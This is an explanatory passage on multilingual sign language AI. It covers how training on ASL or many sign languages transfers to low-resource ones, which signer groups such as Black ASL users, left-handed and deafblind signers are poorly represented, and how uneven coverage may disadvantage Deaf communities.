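Usually it can, if the other language has at least some data of its own. In most published experiments, a model trained first on American Sign Language (ASL), or on many sign languages together, did better in a language with little video than a model without that training. The gains vary widely, and in a few experiments the extra languages made results worse. Researchers have run very few of these experiments on the sign languages with the least data.

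### How several languages share one model

A multilingual translation model uses the same parameters, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, for every language. Developers add short codes to the input to identify the sign language in the video and the written language to translate into. Tanzer and Zhang supply these codes in 90% of their translation examples. In the other 10%, the model has to predict them, so it also learns to tell sign languages apart.

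Training often has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters on a large collection of examples, which may mix many languages. In fine-tuning, they continue with a smaller set from one language. If pretraining improves results in that language, researchers call the improvement transfer. But an adjustment that suits one language may make the model worse at another, which researchers call interference, or negative transfer.

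Researchers have known about this risk from early on. *MLSLT*, which Yin, Zhao and colleagues called the first multilingual sign language translation model, already included a mechanism to control which parameters the languages share.

Some of what a model learns from ASL should help it with other sign languages. In any sign language, it has to follow two hands that move quickly and sometimes hide each other, and recognise the same sign from people with different builds and signing habits. Different sign languages also form signs from the same basic elements, such as handshape, location and movement, and many use space in similar ways.

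Some vocabulary overlaps too. *How to Align Multiple Signed Language Corpora for Better Sign-to-Sign Translations?* (İnan, Zhong and Alikhani, 2025) compares the sign for "snow" in American, Chinese and German Sign Language. In all three, the hands move downwards with bent fingers, although the German signer makes the movement twice.

Most signs don't resemble their meaning so closely, and a model can't learn what an unrelated Icelandic sign means from any amount of ASL video. Someone has to supply at least one labelled example of the sign, and the same is true of any grammar that ASL lacks.

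### What happened in the translation experiments

Tanzer and Zhang compared three versions of a small translation model. The first had learned only from written text before fine-tuning. They pretrained the second on the ASL part of YouTube-SL-25 and the third on the whole corpus, then fine-tuned each version separately for each test. The table gives the BLEURT scores.

| Sign language tested | No signing before fine-tuning | ASL first | All languages first |
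|---|---|---|---|
| American (How2Sign) | 31.2 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| Swiss German | 26.2 | 27.9 | 37.7 |
| Swiss French | 7.2 | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| Swiss Italian | 22.8 | 20.8 | 25.2 |

Pretraining on all the languages gave the best result in every row. Pretraining on ASL alone was less dependable, and it lowered the score for Swiss Italian Sign Language by two points. The corpus contains 18 hours of Swiss German Sign Language, so part of that language's gain may come from training on more of it. This explanation is much less likely for the gains in Swiss French and Swiss Italian Sign Language, since the corpus has almost no video in either.

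Without fine-tuning, the scores for all three Swiss languages stayed below 10, whichever pretraining the model had. Transfer made the available Swiss examples more useful, but they were still necessary. Even after fine-tuning, the translations were often wrong. In one randomly chosen example, the signer said that a woman was allergic to bee stings, and the model wrote that she had a better bee.

The gains may also come from the captions. The ASL videos have English captions, while the full corpus also has captions in German, French and Italian. A model pretrained on the full corpus therefore gets more training in writing the languages of the Swiss tests, which could raise its scores even if it understood the signing no better.

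*Scaling Sign Language Translation* (Zhang, Tanzer and Firat, 2024), a larger follow-up that appeared before the conference version of Tanzer and Zhang's paper, helps to separate the two effects. The researchers used the YouTube videos as they were before Tanzer's manual review, which gave them about 6,600 hours of lower-quality data in up to 80 sign languages, including about 2,800 hours of ASL. They also trained some versions of the model on ordinary text translations and on ASL captions machine-translated into 11 other written languages. The table shows BLEURT scores after fine-tuning for four versions of about the same size.

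| Sign language tested | No signing before fine-tuning | ASL video | ASL video and text | Video in all languages and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 34.0 | 51.7 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| Greek | 22.1 | 37.8 | 49.3 | 53.1 |
| Swiss German, television | 15.4 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| Swiss German, dictionary | 26.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 | 52.5 |
| Swiss French | 7.7 | 15.4 | 28.7 | 37.7 |
| Swiss Italian | 22.8 | 24.2 | 38.6 | 45.1 |
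| Average | 21.5 | 31.1 | 40.9 | 45.4 |

The text raised the average by nearly ten points, without any video in another sign language. Practice in writing the right language can't fully explain the gain, because Greek's score also rose and Greek was not one of the 11 languages. Comparing only the second and last columns of scores would overstate how much the other sign languages helped, since most of that improvement came from text.

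The last two columns are a fairer comparison because they differ mainly in whether training included video in other sign languages. That video added 4.5 points on average. The two languages with the fewest fine-tuning examples gained the most. Swiss French Sign Language, with about 5,600 examples, gained 9.0 points, and Swiss Italian Sign Language, with about 1,900, gained 6.5. ASL gained only 0.3. This is the best published evidence that multilingual training helps translation most where data is scarce, although it comes from only five sign languages.

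A company would probably prefer to run one model for all its languages instead of a separately tuned copy for each. Zhang and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning their largest version on all the tests together, and its average score fell by 1.2 points. Scores rose by 2.6 points for Swiss Italian Sign Language but fell by 4.6 for Swiss German television. Readers couldn't see that difference from a single average, so developers have good reason to publish a score for each language.

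### When more languages made translation worse

Results from smaller collections are much less encouraging. In *Multilingual Sign Language Translation with Unified Datasets and Pose-Based Transformers*, Dal Bianco, Stanchi and colleagues (2025) trained one compact model on existing datasets for German, Greek, Argentinian and Indian sign languages. They repeated examples from the smaller datasets so that the larger ones would not dominate training.

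| Sign language | One language only (BLEU) | All four together | All four, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 9.56 | 4.27 | 9.71 |
| Greek | 94.38 | 63.07 | 95.12 |
| Argentinian | 1.18 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Indian | 2.61 | 0.59 | 2.71 |

Joint training lowered every score, and by more than half for three of the four languages. Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. Dal Bianco and colleagues report that the final models surpassed the single-language ones on three datasets, but two of the gains, 0.10 and 0.15 BLEU, are too small to mean much. Greek did best by a wide margin because its test uses restricted, repetitive phrasing. Joint training followed by fine-tuning barely helped Argentinian and Indian Sign Language, which started with the weakest models.

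Tanzer and Zhang note that adding more sign languages did not consistently improve earlier models trained on the Bible translations in AfriSign and JWSign. They suspect that those models were too small to hold so many languages. The amount and variety of video may also matter, since the successful experiments used thousands of hours from many sources. Nobody has varied model size and data separately in a way that would settle this for low-resource sign languages.

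One possible remedy for the interference is to train a separate model for each family of sign languages. Dal Bianco and colleagues report that a team led by Ruiquan Zhang reduced it this way, using software to sort the languages into families.

### Icelandic: two clips per sign

About 2,000 people use Icelandic Sign Language, about 300 of them natively. *Isolated Sign Language Recognition for Icelandic Sign Language* is a much harder test of transfer than the translation studies because the researchers had so little data. They took 1,845 clips of 849 signs, less than two hours of video, from the online dictionary. For 732 of the signs, they had only two clips, each showing a different person, so they used one for training and the other for testing.

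They tried two open-source recognition programs. Trained only on Icelandic data, the better one, SPOTER, identified 71 of the 849 test clips, or 8.4%. When the researchers first pretrained it on ASL Citizen, the large collection of single ASL signs, and then fine-tuned it on the Icelandic data, it identified 192, or 22.6%.

The fine-tuning method made a large difference. For the best version, the researchers left the pretrained encoder unchanged for the first 30 passes through the Icelandic data. When they adjusted the whole model from the first pass, accuracy reached only 13.4%. A likely reason is that a few hundred Icelandic clips can quickly overwrite what the encoder learned from ASL.

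The other program, OpenHands, identified only 12 clips when trained on Icelandic alone. It identified 245, or 28.9%, when trained jointly on Icelandic and eight datasets in American, Turkish, German, Indian, Greek and Argentinian sign languages. This result doesn't prove that joint training is better than pretraining on ASL, because the two programs process the landmarks differently and were trained on different data.

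Joint training also introduced a new type of error. The multilingual program had to choose among 5,732 signs from all seven languages, and it labelled 137 of the Icelandic test clips as signs from another language. In 88 cases that language was ASL. For example, it labelled the Icelandic sign for "jungle" as the ASL sign for "trees". The two signs may look alike, but the researchers did not compare the videos. A dictionary app could avoid these errors by limiting its choices to Icelandic signs.

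Each result comes from a single training run, so repeating the training could easily change the exact figures. The improvements are probably too large to be due to chance. Still, the best model was wrong about seven times in ten, and the researchers say none of their models is ready for use, even in a dictionary.

### Searching a dictionary in a language the model has never seen

*Studies on Sign Language Retrieval in Low-Resource Dictionary Settings*, from November 2026, describes an approach that needs no training in the new language at all. The researchers trained an encoder only on ASL Citizen. It converts the landmarks from a clip into a list of 128 numbers, and clips of the same sign should end up with similar lists even when different people made them. In the version that worked best, training reduces this quantity for each pair of clips that show the same sign:

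loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the two matching clips. Each s₋ is the similarity between the first clip and a clip of some other sign, and Σ sums over these. The number τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest wrong matches. The loss falls as matching clips become more similar and clips of different signs become less similar.

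An ordinary recognition program learns a fixed list of signs, but this encoder only learns how to compare two clips. To add a language, a developer runs its dictionary videos through the encoder and stores the results. A user then performs a sign in front of a camera, and the software looks for the most similar entry. Storing 10,000 signs takes about five megabytes.

The researchers tested the encoder on six other sign languages, with one stored clip for each sign. They compared it with a method that needs no training, which tracks hand angles over time and stretches one clip to match the speed of the other. The table shows how often the first result was correct.

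| Sign language | Signs to choose from | Matching without training | Encoder trained on ASL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 226 | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| Russian | 1,000 | 16.0% | 36.4% |
| Indian | 262 | 21.5% | 59.9% |
| Argentinian | 64 | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Pakistani | 31 | 58.8% | 74.9% |
| Sri Lankan | 383 | 29.3% | 50.5% |

The encoder scored higher in all six languages, by an average of 23 points. These figures are for a conventional design that the researchers chose before they knew the results. A later version, which processes the body and each hand separately, raised the encoder's average score from 59% to 68%. The 68% may be slightly too high, because the researchers had seen some results for these languages before choosing which further designs to try.

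Most of the useful information was in the hands. In a version of the test with more stored clips, hiding the hands from the encoder lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 30.2%, while hiding the body lowered it only to 72.9%. The researchers left out nearly all facial landmarks, so the study can't show whether anything a model learns about non-manual markers in ASL carries over to other languages.

These datasets are also easier to search than a real dictionary. They contain far fewer signs, and most come from research recordings with several clips of each sign. When the researchers searched a real Indian Sign Language dictionary of 4,765 words, the first result was correct only 17.3% to 19.0% of the time, depending on the version. An untrained encoder with random parameters was correct 13.0% of the time, so training on ASL added four to six percentage points.

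That 13.0% is surprisingly high for an untrained system, possibly because the same person appears in some dictionary entries and the clips used to search for them. The researchers could not rule this out. On another Indian dataset, allowing such matches raised the accuracy of one version by about 21 points. Someone who does not appear in the dictionary might therefore get worse results than the study reports.

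### Do related sign languages help more?

Linguists would expect a model trained on French Sign Language to be more useful for a related language than for an unrelated one, but the experiments so far can't confirm this. The dictionary study notes that French Sign Language influenced both ASL and Russian Sign Language, which might have given Russian Sign Language an advantage. It had the lowest score of the six, but it also had by far the most signs to choose from, so its score doesn't show whether being related helps.

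*The Influence of Iconicity in Transfer Learning for Sign Language Recognition* (Artiaga, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of resemblance more directly. The study used signs that look like what they mean, on the theory that these are more alike across languages. Pretraining on such signs from Chinese Sign Language raised accuracy on a set of Arabic signs from 80.15% to 85.78%. But accuracy still reached 85.63% after pretraining on Chinese signs that don't obviously resemble their meaning.

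In a second pair, from Greek to Flemish Sign Language, the signs that resemble their meaning raised accuracy from 90.28% to 91.25%, and the others left it unchanged. The Chinese result suggests the model mostly learned something general about reading hand movements. If so, a distant sign language with plenty of good video may be more useful than a closely related one with very little.

*Cross-Sign Language Transfer Learning Using Domain Adaptation with Multi-scale Temporal Alignment* (Artiaga, Li and colleagues, 2026; journal version 2023) compared two ways of transferring what a model had learned from Argentinian and Chinese signs to improve recognition of ASL. ASL was the language short of data here because the dataset had few clips of each sign. The researchers concluded that ordinary pretraining is not enough when the two sets of videos differ as much as those of two sign languages do.

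The researchers had more success with domain adaptation, which trains a second network to identify the language of a clip and trains the first network to make that difficult. The first network then relies more on features the two languages share. The method worked best when the researchers matched short stretches of movement instead of longer ones.

To find out whether family relationships between sign languages matter, researchers would need to keep everything else the same, which none of these experiments did. They could pretrain one model on 50 hours of French Sign Language and another on 50 hours of Japanese Sign Language, then fine-tune both on Swiss French Sign Language. They would also have to use captions in the same written language, since the 2024 study found that text alone can change the scores a lot.

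### What supports Google's claim about joint training

Google DeepMind makes the most ambitious claim for transfer. It says that SL2T learned "shared underlying structures" from training on many languages, dialects and levels of proficiency, and that the model outperformed single-language models in the company's experiments. In its announcement, the company doesn't say which languages it compared or how large the difference was.

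The claim is plausible. SL2T has far more data than any of the models above, and Zhang and Tanzer, who are members of its team or their colleagues, had already found gains from multilingual training. But the missing details matter because those earlier studies show that the gains can differ greatly between languages. In the fairest comparison from 2024, adding other sign languages raised scores by 0.3 points for ASL and 9.0 for Swiss French Sign Language. If Google compared the models only on ASL, the result would show that smaller languages help the largest one, which is of little use to people who sign Swiss French Sign Language.

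### Most languages have no test

Researchers can measure transfer only in languages that have a test, and tests tend to exist where someone has already collected data. Zhang and colleagues trained models on up to 80 sign languages but tested them on five, and they acknowledge that they lacked the benchmarks to understand what the models could do in the rest. Three of the five are the sign languages of Switzerland, thanks to the country's online dictionary. None of the translation gains reported above is in an African or Southeast Asian sign language.

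The Swiss results may not apply to those languages. Developers fine-tuned on training examples from the same dictionary as the Swiss tests. A language without such examples depends on how well the model translates without fine-tuning, and the Swiss scores under that condition were below 10 in Tanzer and Zhang's study. The written language may cause further difficulty, because a decoder has far more text to learn from in German, French and Italian than in many other languages.

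A test takes much less video than a training corpus. The Swiss Italian test contains only 250 sentences. If a Deaf association and a research team recorded that many in Kenyan Sign Language, with checked translations, any developer who claims to cover the language could report a score for it. Tanzer and Zhang similarly recommend extending FLEURS-ASL to more sign languages. Because its sentences exist in many written languages, signers could start from a translation in a language they know.

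## Which signers are left out within a supported sign language?

A test score measures how well a system works for signers like those in the test. FLEURS-ASL, for example, has only five signers, all professional interpreters. A system could do well on that test and still work badly for a left-handed signer, or for someone who learned American Sign Language (ASL) at 30.

Developers could check for this by reporting accuracy for each group of signers, but they often lack the demographic information they need. Ni and colleagues found that this information was rarely published for the datasets in their survey. For most groups, there is evidence about who appears in the videos, but little or none about how often systems misread their signing. A shortage of data doesn't prove that a system makes more errors, because a model may still be accurate for people who rarely appear in its training data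 if they sign much like everyone else.

### How much does accuracy depend on the signer?

In the most common translation tests, the same people appear in the training and test videos. *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* (Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues, 2025) instead tests systems on signers who weren't in the training videos. The researchers used PHOENIX-2014T, the collection of German weather forecasts, which has nine signers. They trained three gloss-free systems nine times each, reserving a different signer for the final test each time. The table shows the BLEU scores.

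| System | Usual test | Average for unseen signers | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 | 3.59 to 17.30 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 | 7.94 to 13.38 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 | 2.58 to 5.43 |

SignCL was the best system on the usual test but by far the worst with new signers. When one of them signed that the night would be mostly clear, SignCL translated this as a forecast of rain between Rhineland-Palatinate and Brandenburg.

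Less training data can't explain the whole drop, because in one of the nine rounds the systems had about 800 more training videos than usual and GFSLT-VLP still scored only 13.95. Memorisation probably doesn't explain it either, since few sentences recur in this dataset. Memorisation is a bigger problem in CSL-Daily, the Chinese dataset, where several people sign the same sentences and the usual test can include sentences from the training videos.

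The lowest and highest scores don't reliably show which people are hard to translate. GFSLT-VLP did worst on the eighth signer, but GASLT's score for that person was close to its own average. GFSLT-VLP's best score came from a signer with only 47 clips. All nine signers are professional interpreters, so we can't tell from these results how accuracy varies with dialect or age. The results do show that a system trained on so few people can lose more than half its score when it is tested on someone new. Systems trained on thousands of signers may lose much less.

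The problem extends beyond these three systems. *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* (2024) describes a later analysis of its German Sign Language data that also found lower accuracy for signers who weren't included in training.

Researchers compared accuracy by gender for a recognition model released with ASL Citizen, the collection of single ASL signs, by dividing its accuracy for women by its accuracy for men. When they retrained the model using the lower-quality videos more often, both the ratio and the overall accuracy improved, so video quality was probably part of the problem. Comparable figures for the groups discussed below are hard to find.

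### Regional dialects and Black ASL

*JSL-DC* (2026) introduces a dataset of single signs in Japanese Sign Language, which varies between regions and even between schools. The dataset is not meant to cover that variation. Its first planned use is an app that teaches hearing parents one version of each sign so they can communicate with their deaf children.

One version of each sign may be enough for a parent who is just starting, though the family might prefer the version used at the child's school. The developers also suggest another use, a dictionary that lets deaf people look up Japanese words by signing them, and there a single version would be a serious limitation. A recognition program chooses from a fixed list, so if a user's regional sign is missing, the program may offer the word for a similar-looking sign. The developers agree that a dictionary should support dialects.

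Some datasets include regional variety. The German recordings in *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* come from various parts of the country, but the work does not address differences in the size or speed of signing in communities outside Germany. YouTube-SL-25, a large web collection, probably includes many dialects too. Tanzer and Zhang label its videos only by language, so researchers can't use those labels to measure how much of each dialect it contains or to test the dialects separately.

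Many Black signers in the United States use a distinct dialect called Black ASL, as *Nothing about us without us* (2025), a global survey of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, notes. The dialect developed in racially segregated schools for deaf children. Northeastern University (2026) gives it as an example in an article on what goes wrong when developers treat a sign language as uniform.

There appear to be no published accuracy figures for Black ASL. Google DeepMind says it trained SL2T, the model behind its phone feature, on diverse dialects, but its announcement doesn't name them or give accuracy figures for any of them. A Black ASL signer therefore can't tell from it how well the feature is likely to work for them.

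Systems that generate signing have a different problem, because they must choose which variant to show. A model trained mostly on one group's signing will tend to use that group's signs for everyone. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that biased training data could erase regional and minority variation.

### Skin tone

Tanzer and Zhang used an automatic classifier to estimate the skin tones of the people in YouTube-SL-25 on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Monk 2 alone accounted for about 80% of the hours. The five darkest categories, Monk 6 to 10, together made up only 1.9%, or about 60 hours.

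These figures are approximate. The classifier is proprietary, so outsiders can't check it, and Tanzer and Zhang say its predictions are meaningful only in aggregate. It could easily mislabel an individual, especially in poor light. Still, its errors would have to be very large for darker skin to be well represented.

The 1.9% also combines two gaps. YouTube-SL-25 lists no African sign languages, so some people with darker skin are missing because their languages are missing. Others may be missing from languages the corpus includes. Tanzer and Zhang attribute part of the imbalance to the large share of video from richer countries. India and Brazil, the only countries in the Global South with a significant share, supply about a tenth of the hours. Because the estimate isn't broken down by language, it can't show how well the ASL videos represent Black Americans. It also can't show how much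 Black ASL the videos contain, because skin tone doesn't indicate dialect.

Whether this imbalance causes errors depends partly on a system's input. A model that processes the original images could learn to rely on the contrast between light hands and a dark background. Pose landmarks contain only positions, not colour, and *JSL-DC* predicts that systems using them will cope well with different skin tones, though all the participants in its own dataset are Japanese.

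That expectation depends on the tracking software, which has to find the hands in the original picture before it can record their positions. *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing*, whose German signers are mostly white, likewise assumes that skin colour won't affect the results as long as the tracker isn't biased. If a tracker loses dark-skinned hands more often than light-skinned ones in dim light, translations will be less accurate for dark-skinned signers. The face-recognition software that counted signers in the JWSign Bible videos worked less well on Black and Asian people. Trackers are a different kind of software and may not share this bias, but the result is a reason to test the assumption.

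### Left-handed and one-handed signing

Most signers make one-handed signs with their dominant hand, which also does most of the moving in many two-handed signs. A left-handed person's signing can therefore look like a mirror image of most of a model's training data. Ni and colleagues put the share of left-handed people at about 10% and found that datasets seldom record which hand a signer prefers.

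If 10% of signers are left-handed, a dataset with nine randomly chosen signers would have a 39% chance of including no left-handed people (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). A large difference in accuracy could also go unnoticed in an overall score. If a hypothetical system recognised 80% of right-handed people's signs but only 40% of left-handed people's, its average would be 76%, and nobody could detect the gap from a test that didn't record handedness.

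Developers can create artificial left-handed examples by mirroring their videos or the landmark coordinates. This is easy, but it also reverses directions. A signer describing a car turning left would appear to describe it turning right, so the written translation would be wrong unless someone changed it too.

Google DeepMind says it worked on "ensuring fairness" for left-handed signers and on improving SL2T's performance with one-handed signing. A person holding a phone has to adapt two-handed signs to one hand, which gives the model less information to distinguish them from similar signs. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for left-handed signers or one-handed signing, so it is unknown how far the company has closed any gap.

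### Interpreters and native signers

Much of the footage in the largest video collections comes from television interpreters, who are often hearing and may have learned to sign as adults. Some interpreters are native signers, meaning they grew up with a sign language, including some who are deaf and some hearing interpreters with deaf parents. But even for fluent signers, interpreting live speech is a different task from expressing their own thoughts.

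Suppose a presenter says, "The cat is sitting on the wall." A deaf person might sign the wall first, keep one hand in place to represent it, and set the other hand on top as the cat, using space to show how the two are related. An interpreter who is already listening to the next sentence may find it quicker to sign the cat, the sitting and the wall in roughly the English order.

A translation model trained on thousands of such clips can learn that signs usually come in the same order as the words in the subtitle. It will have been trained on few examples of signing that starts with the wall and shows the rest through position. A production model trained on the same clips would learn to generate the English-like version.

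Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that heavy use of broadcast video could establish these forms as representative of sign languages. They base this warning on how interpreters work and don't measure the effect. Researchers could measure it by training one copy of a model on interpreted signing and another on the same amount of native signing, then testing both on deaf people's conversations.

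The people who assemble interpreted video may not sign the languages in it either. Hearing people did most of the work on the TUB collection. One team member uses German Sign Language, and none uses any of the other 11 languages. Avramidis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have led to mistakes in identifying languages or judging captions.

British Sign Language is considered well covered largely because of BOBSL, a dataset of interpreted BBC broadcasts, even if little of the signing in it resembles how deaf people in Britain sign at home.

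### Late learners and age

Many deaf people don't encounter a sign language in early childhood and later become fluent to varying degrees. Tanzer and Zhang therefore accepted videos of learners who seemed reasonably competent. They argue that models should understand less proficient signers, and that including these videos shouldn't make a model worse at understanding native signers, because the two groups are easy to tell apart. They are more cautious about using the videos to train models that generate signing, since these may copy learners' mistakes.

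*ASL and AI tools*, a 2025 position statement from the linguistics department of Gallaudet University, the university for deaf students in Washington, is stricter. It advises developers not to train on new signers or hearing interpreters at all. The linguist Julie Hochgesang says that students' homework videos have flooded the internet, and the statement warns that such convenient sources lead to very low-quality output.

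The disagreement is partly about which learners to include. A hearing student who uploads a homework assignment may stop signing when the course ends, but a deaf person who learned ASL at 15 may have used it every day since and needs a system that understands them. Gallaudet University describes suitable contributors in two ways. Hochgesang calls for people who grew up using the language, while the written summary asks for people who use it every day, which would include many late learners.

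Tanzer and Zhang's argument is convincing for systems that read signing, but they did not test it by comparing accuracy for native signers and late learners. Google DeepMind says SL2T's training data includes different levels of proficiency, but it also does not give results for each level.

Age has received even less attention. The German data behind *Real-Time Multilingual Sign Language Processing* is unusually careful in including equal numbers of people from different age groups. Sign languages change over time, so older people may use signs that are rare in recent web videos. Children have smaller hands and are still learning to form signs clearly. Videos of them may also be harder to obtain, as with the closed corpus of children learning Kata Kolok. Both groups could plausibly get worse results, but there appear to be no published translation scores by age.

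### Deafblind signers

Some deafblind people follow signing by touch, resting their hands on the other person's hands. A system like SL2T could in principle translate their own signing, because the camera can film them even if they can't see the screen. They would have to stay in the picture without visual feedback. They would also need a braille display or a similar device to read a reply, because a signing avatar on a screen would be useless to someone with no sight.

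Translating both sides of a tactile conversation would be much harder. The signers' hands overlap, so each hides part of the other's signing from the camera. Some of the meaning may also depend on pressure or contact that video barely records. Tanzer and Zhang's baseline model accepts only one signer at a time, and they knew of no earlier research on translating videos with several signers, even when everyone is easy to see.

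Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list deafblind practices among the variation that AI could erase, but report no tests with deafblind people. None of the main translation datasets focuses on tactile signing, so a developer who wanted to support it would have to start by recording some.

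## How can uneven coverage disadvantage Deaf communities?

Deaf people lose little by not having a translation app that works too badly to use or that nobody in their community wants. Anyone who considers uneven coverage unfair therefore has to explain what people lose. The four main arguments concern access to information, pressure on smaller sign languages, the replacement of interpreters and the use of signers' videos. Some of their premises are well supported, while others are predictions.

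### Sign languages in law

All four arguments are stronger if deaf people have a right to use their own sign language. The main legal basis for such a right is the 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which defines "language" to include signed languages. Governments that join the treaty agree to accept sign languages in official dealings, promote their use and help deaf children learn them at school. The treaty also says governments should provide "live assistance" in public buildings, including professional sign language interpreters. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Deafness* interprets the convention as recognising national sign languages as equal to spoken ones.

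These duties fall on governments, which must ensure that private organisations serving the public take accessibility into account. The convention doesn't bind those organisations directly, so a company that releases a product only in American Sign Language (ASL) isn't itself breaking it. A government that replaced hospital interpreters with automated signing would find it harder to show that it was complying, because the convention uses the words "live" and "professional".

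Most countries have not recognised a sign language in their own law. The World Federation of the Deaf's *The Legal Recognition of National Sign Languages* lists 82 of 195 countries (42%) that had done so by 21 November 2025. The federation had counted 78 in September 2024, and the 2025 entries for Azerbaijan, Cuba, Japan and Lesotho would account for the increase. Recognition is much more common in Europe, where the European Union of the Deaf's *Data on sign language rights in Europe* lists it in 29 of 31 countries. In 17 of the 31, the law treats refusing the national sign language as discrimination on the grounds of language.

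Legal recognition of a sign language can mean very different things. New Zealand made its sign language an official language in 2006, whereas Russian law recognises Russian Sign Language as a means of interpersonal communication. Even a strong law may leave gaps. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Use and challenges of national sign languages in EU Member States* (2026) found that courts and government offices widely provide interpreting, but people still can't petition most national parliaments in a sign language.

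Legal recognition also has little to do with coverage. Neither the United States nor China is on the World Federation of the Deaf's list of countries that legally recognise a sign language, although American and Chinese Sign Language have some of the largest datasets. (Canadian law does recognise ASL.) Nine African countries are on the list, yet YouTube-SL-25 lists no African sign languages. Signers may therefore have a legal right to use a language that no product accepts.

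### The 2025 survey

*Nothing about us without us*, published in December 2025, reports what deaf and hard-of-hearing people in several parts of the world think of sign language technology. The researchers contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and posted in 39 Facebook groups. They offered the questionnaire in nine written languages, with Chinese in two scripts. It had both multiple-choice and open questions, and they sorted the written answers by theme.

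Between June 2024 and May 2025, the researchers received only 42 responses, from 21 deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and nine hearing people. If someone had lived in several countries, the researchers divided that person's response between the continents. North America accounts for about 15 of the 33 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, Africa for six, Europe for nearly six, Oceania for nearly four and Asia for just over two. The results include nobody from South America, although the researchers looked for participants there.

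| Answer | Deaf | Hard-of-hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign language technologies should be developed | 62% | 67% | 89% |
| They should not be developed | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Another answer, often a conditional one | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Translation would be a benefit | 57% | 50% | 67% |
| There would be no benefits | 14% | 8% | 11% |

The percentages are imprecise because each deaf respondent accounts for almost five percentage points and each hearing respondent for 11. The questionnaire also counted dictionaries and video editing tools as sign language technology, so the first row does not measure support for automatic translation.

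More than 80% of both deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents expected services to become more widely available. But 28 of the 42 respondents were concerned that hearing people would profit from the technology, and 28 that few deaf people were leading or contributing. Several people who neither supported nor opposed development said their view depended on deaf people's involvement.

#### Do priorities differ between countries?

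The study's sample is too small to rank priorities by country. Its 42 respondents were spread over five continents, so most countries would have had only one or two, if any. However, among the 14 who had lived in a country with a sign language law, half saw deafness purely as a cultural identity, compared with 21% of the 28 who hadn't. Most of those 28 saw it as both a cultural identity and a disability.

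This might mean that laws influence how people think about deafness, but the comparison is weak. The World Federation lists no such law for the United States, so the second group may be mostly Americans. The comparison is also about identity, so it provides little evidence of what people want from technology.

Access to interpreters may better explain why priorities differ. Nine respondents mentioned a shortage of interpreters or limited access to them, and some saw technology as a way to fill that gap. Others worried about losing the interpreters they had. The researchers conclude that the availability of interpreters appears to shape opinion, but they don't give figures for each country.

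Local complaints also varied, and some were about problems that a translation app would not solve. One respondent said that Ontario, Canada, had added ASL to its high school curriculum without having anyone to teach it. Another said that Australia gave too little weight to Deaf-led organisations and the parents of deaf children.

The survey probably missed many of the people with the most at stake. Respondents needed internet access and had to read and write one of the nine languages, since the questionnaire was not in a sign language. The researchers are all hearing and acknowledge that this may have affected their interpretation. The questionnaire also did not ask whether technology should cover more sign languages, so the answers relate only indirectly to the arguments below.

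### Unequal access to information

The first argument is the simplest. The words in brackets show how well supported each premise is.

1. Some people can sign to a device to write messages or search for information, but most signers can't. (Documented)
2. The others have to write in a spoken language, which is a second language for many deaf people. (Documented)
3. Writing takes them longer, or they miss information they could have found by signing. (Mostly predicted)
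4. They are therefore at a disadvantage compared with signers of supported languages. (Follows if the third premise is true)

Suppose two deaf people want to find out why their trains are late. One signs the question in ASL to a phone. The other uses Ghanaian Sign Language and has to type the question in English. If the second person writes English easily, typing takes only a few seconds longer. But if they struggle with English, they may choose the wrong search terms or give up.

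Many deaf people struggle with a written language. Some had too little access to any language in early childhood, which can make reading and writing harder for life. Nobody seems to have measured how much a signing tool helps them. Google DeepMind compared signing with typing, but it included only ASL signers and gave no figures. Researchers could test this by giving people the same search tasks by signing and by typing, then comparing the answers they found.

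In each group of survey respondents, between 30% and 50% chose less need to read, write or type as a benefit, far fewer than chose wider availability of services. But people who struggle with writing were less likely to complete a written survey, so the results may understate how much these people would value signing to a device.

The main objection is that today's tools offer deaf people little, or mainly serve hearing people, so deaf people don't lose much when a tool leaves out their language. *Cripping AI* (2026) asks whom sign language technologies are for, and recommends giving priority to systems that directly benefit deaf communities or help hearing people learn to sign. De Meulder (2025), in *Deaf in AI*, gives the example of gloves that turn signs into text or speech but don't translate the hearing person's reply.

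This objection is stronger against the gloves than against dictation and search. A deaf person who signs a search query chooses when to use the tool and gets the results. But the results are usually in written English, so someone who finds English difficult, and would gain the most from signing the question, may not understand the answer. Dictation will solve only half of that person's problem until tools can also answer in good signing.

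The benefits of automated signing may not stay small. One survey respondent described automatic captions as life-changing because they gradually made YouTube usable, even though they were still imperfect, and expected automated signing to develop in a similar way. If it does, a language left out now could fall further behind with every improvement. De Meulder predicts that signers of large, well-established languages such as ASL and Brazilian Sign Language might benefit more than signers of languages with much smaller datasets.

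Some sign languages have more tools than others, but the resulting disadvantage is probably modest for now. It will matter much more if employers, schools or public services start to assume that everyone can use such tools. For example, a job application that accepts signed answers in ASL but not in other sign languages would give ASL signers an advantage in hiring, which matters more than a faster web search.

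### Pressure on smaller sign languages

Uneven coverage might also affect which sign language people use.

1. Schools and families sometimes adopt a sign language because it comes with teachers and materials. (Documented)
2. AI tools will make well-covered languages more attractive in the same way. (Predicted)
3. Enough people will switch to weaken the local language. (Predicted)
4. Weakening a community's language harms the community. (A moral claim, consistent with the convention's support for the linguistic identity of deaf people)

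Many deaf schools in West Africa teach in the form of ASL that the missionary Andrew Foster introduced. It could spread without suiting the region better than a local language because it came with people who were willing and able to teach in it. This is the clearest precedent for a sign language spreading because of the support behind it.

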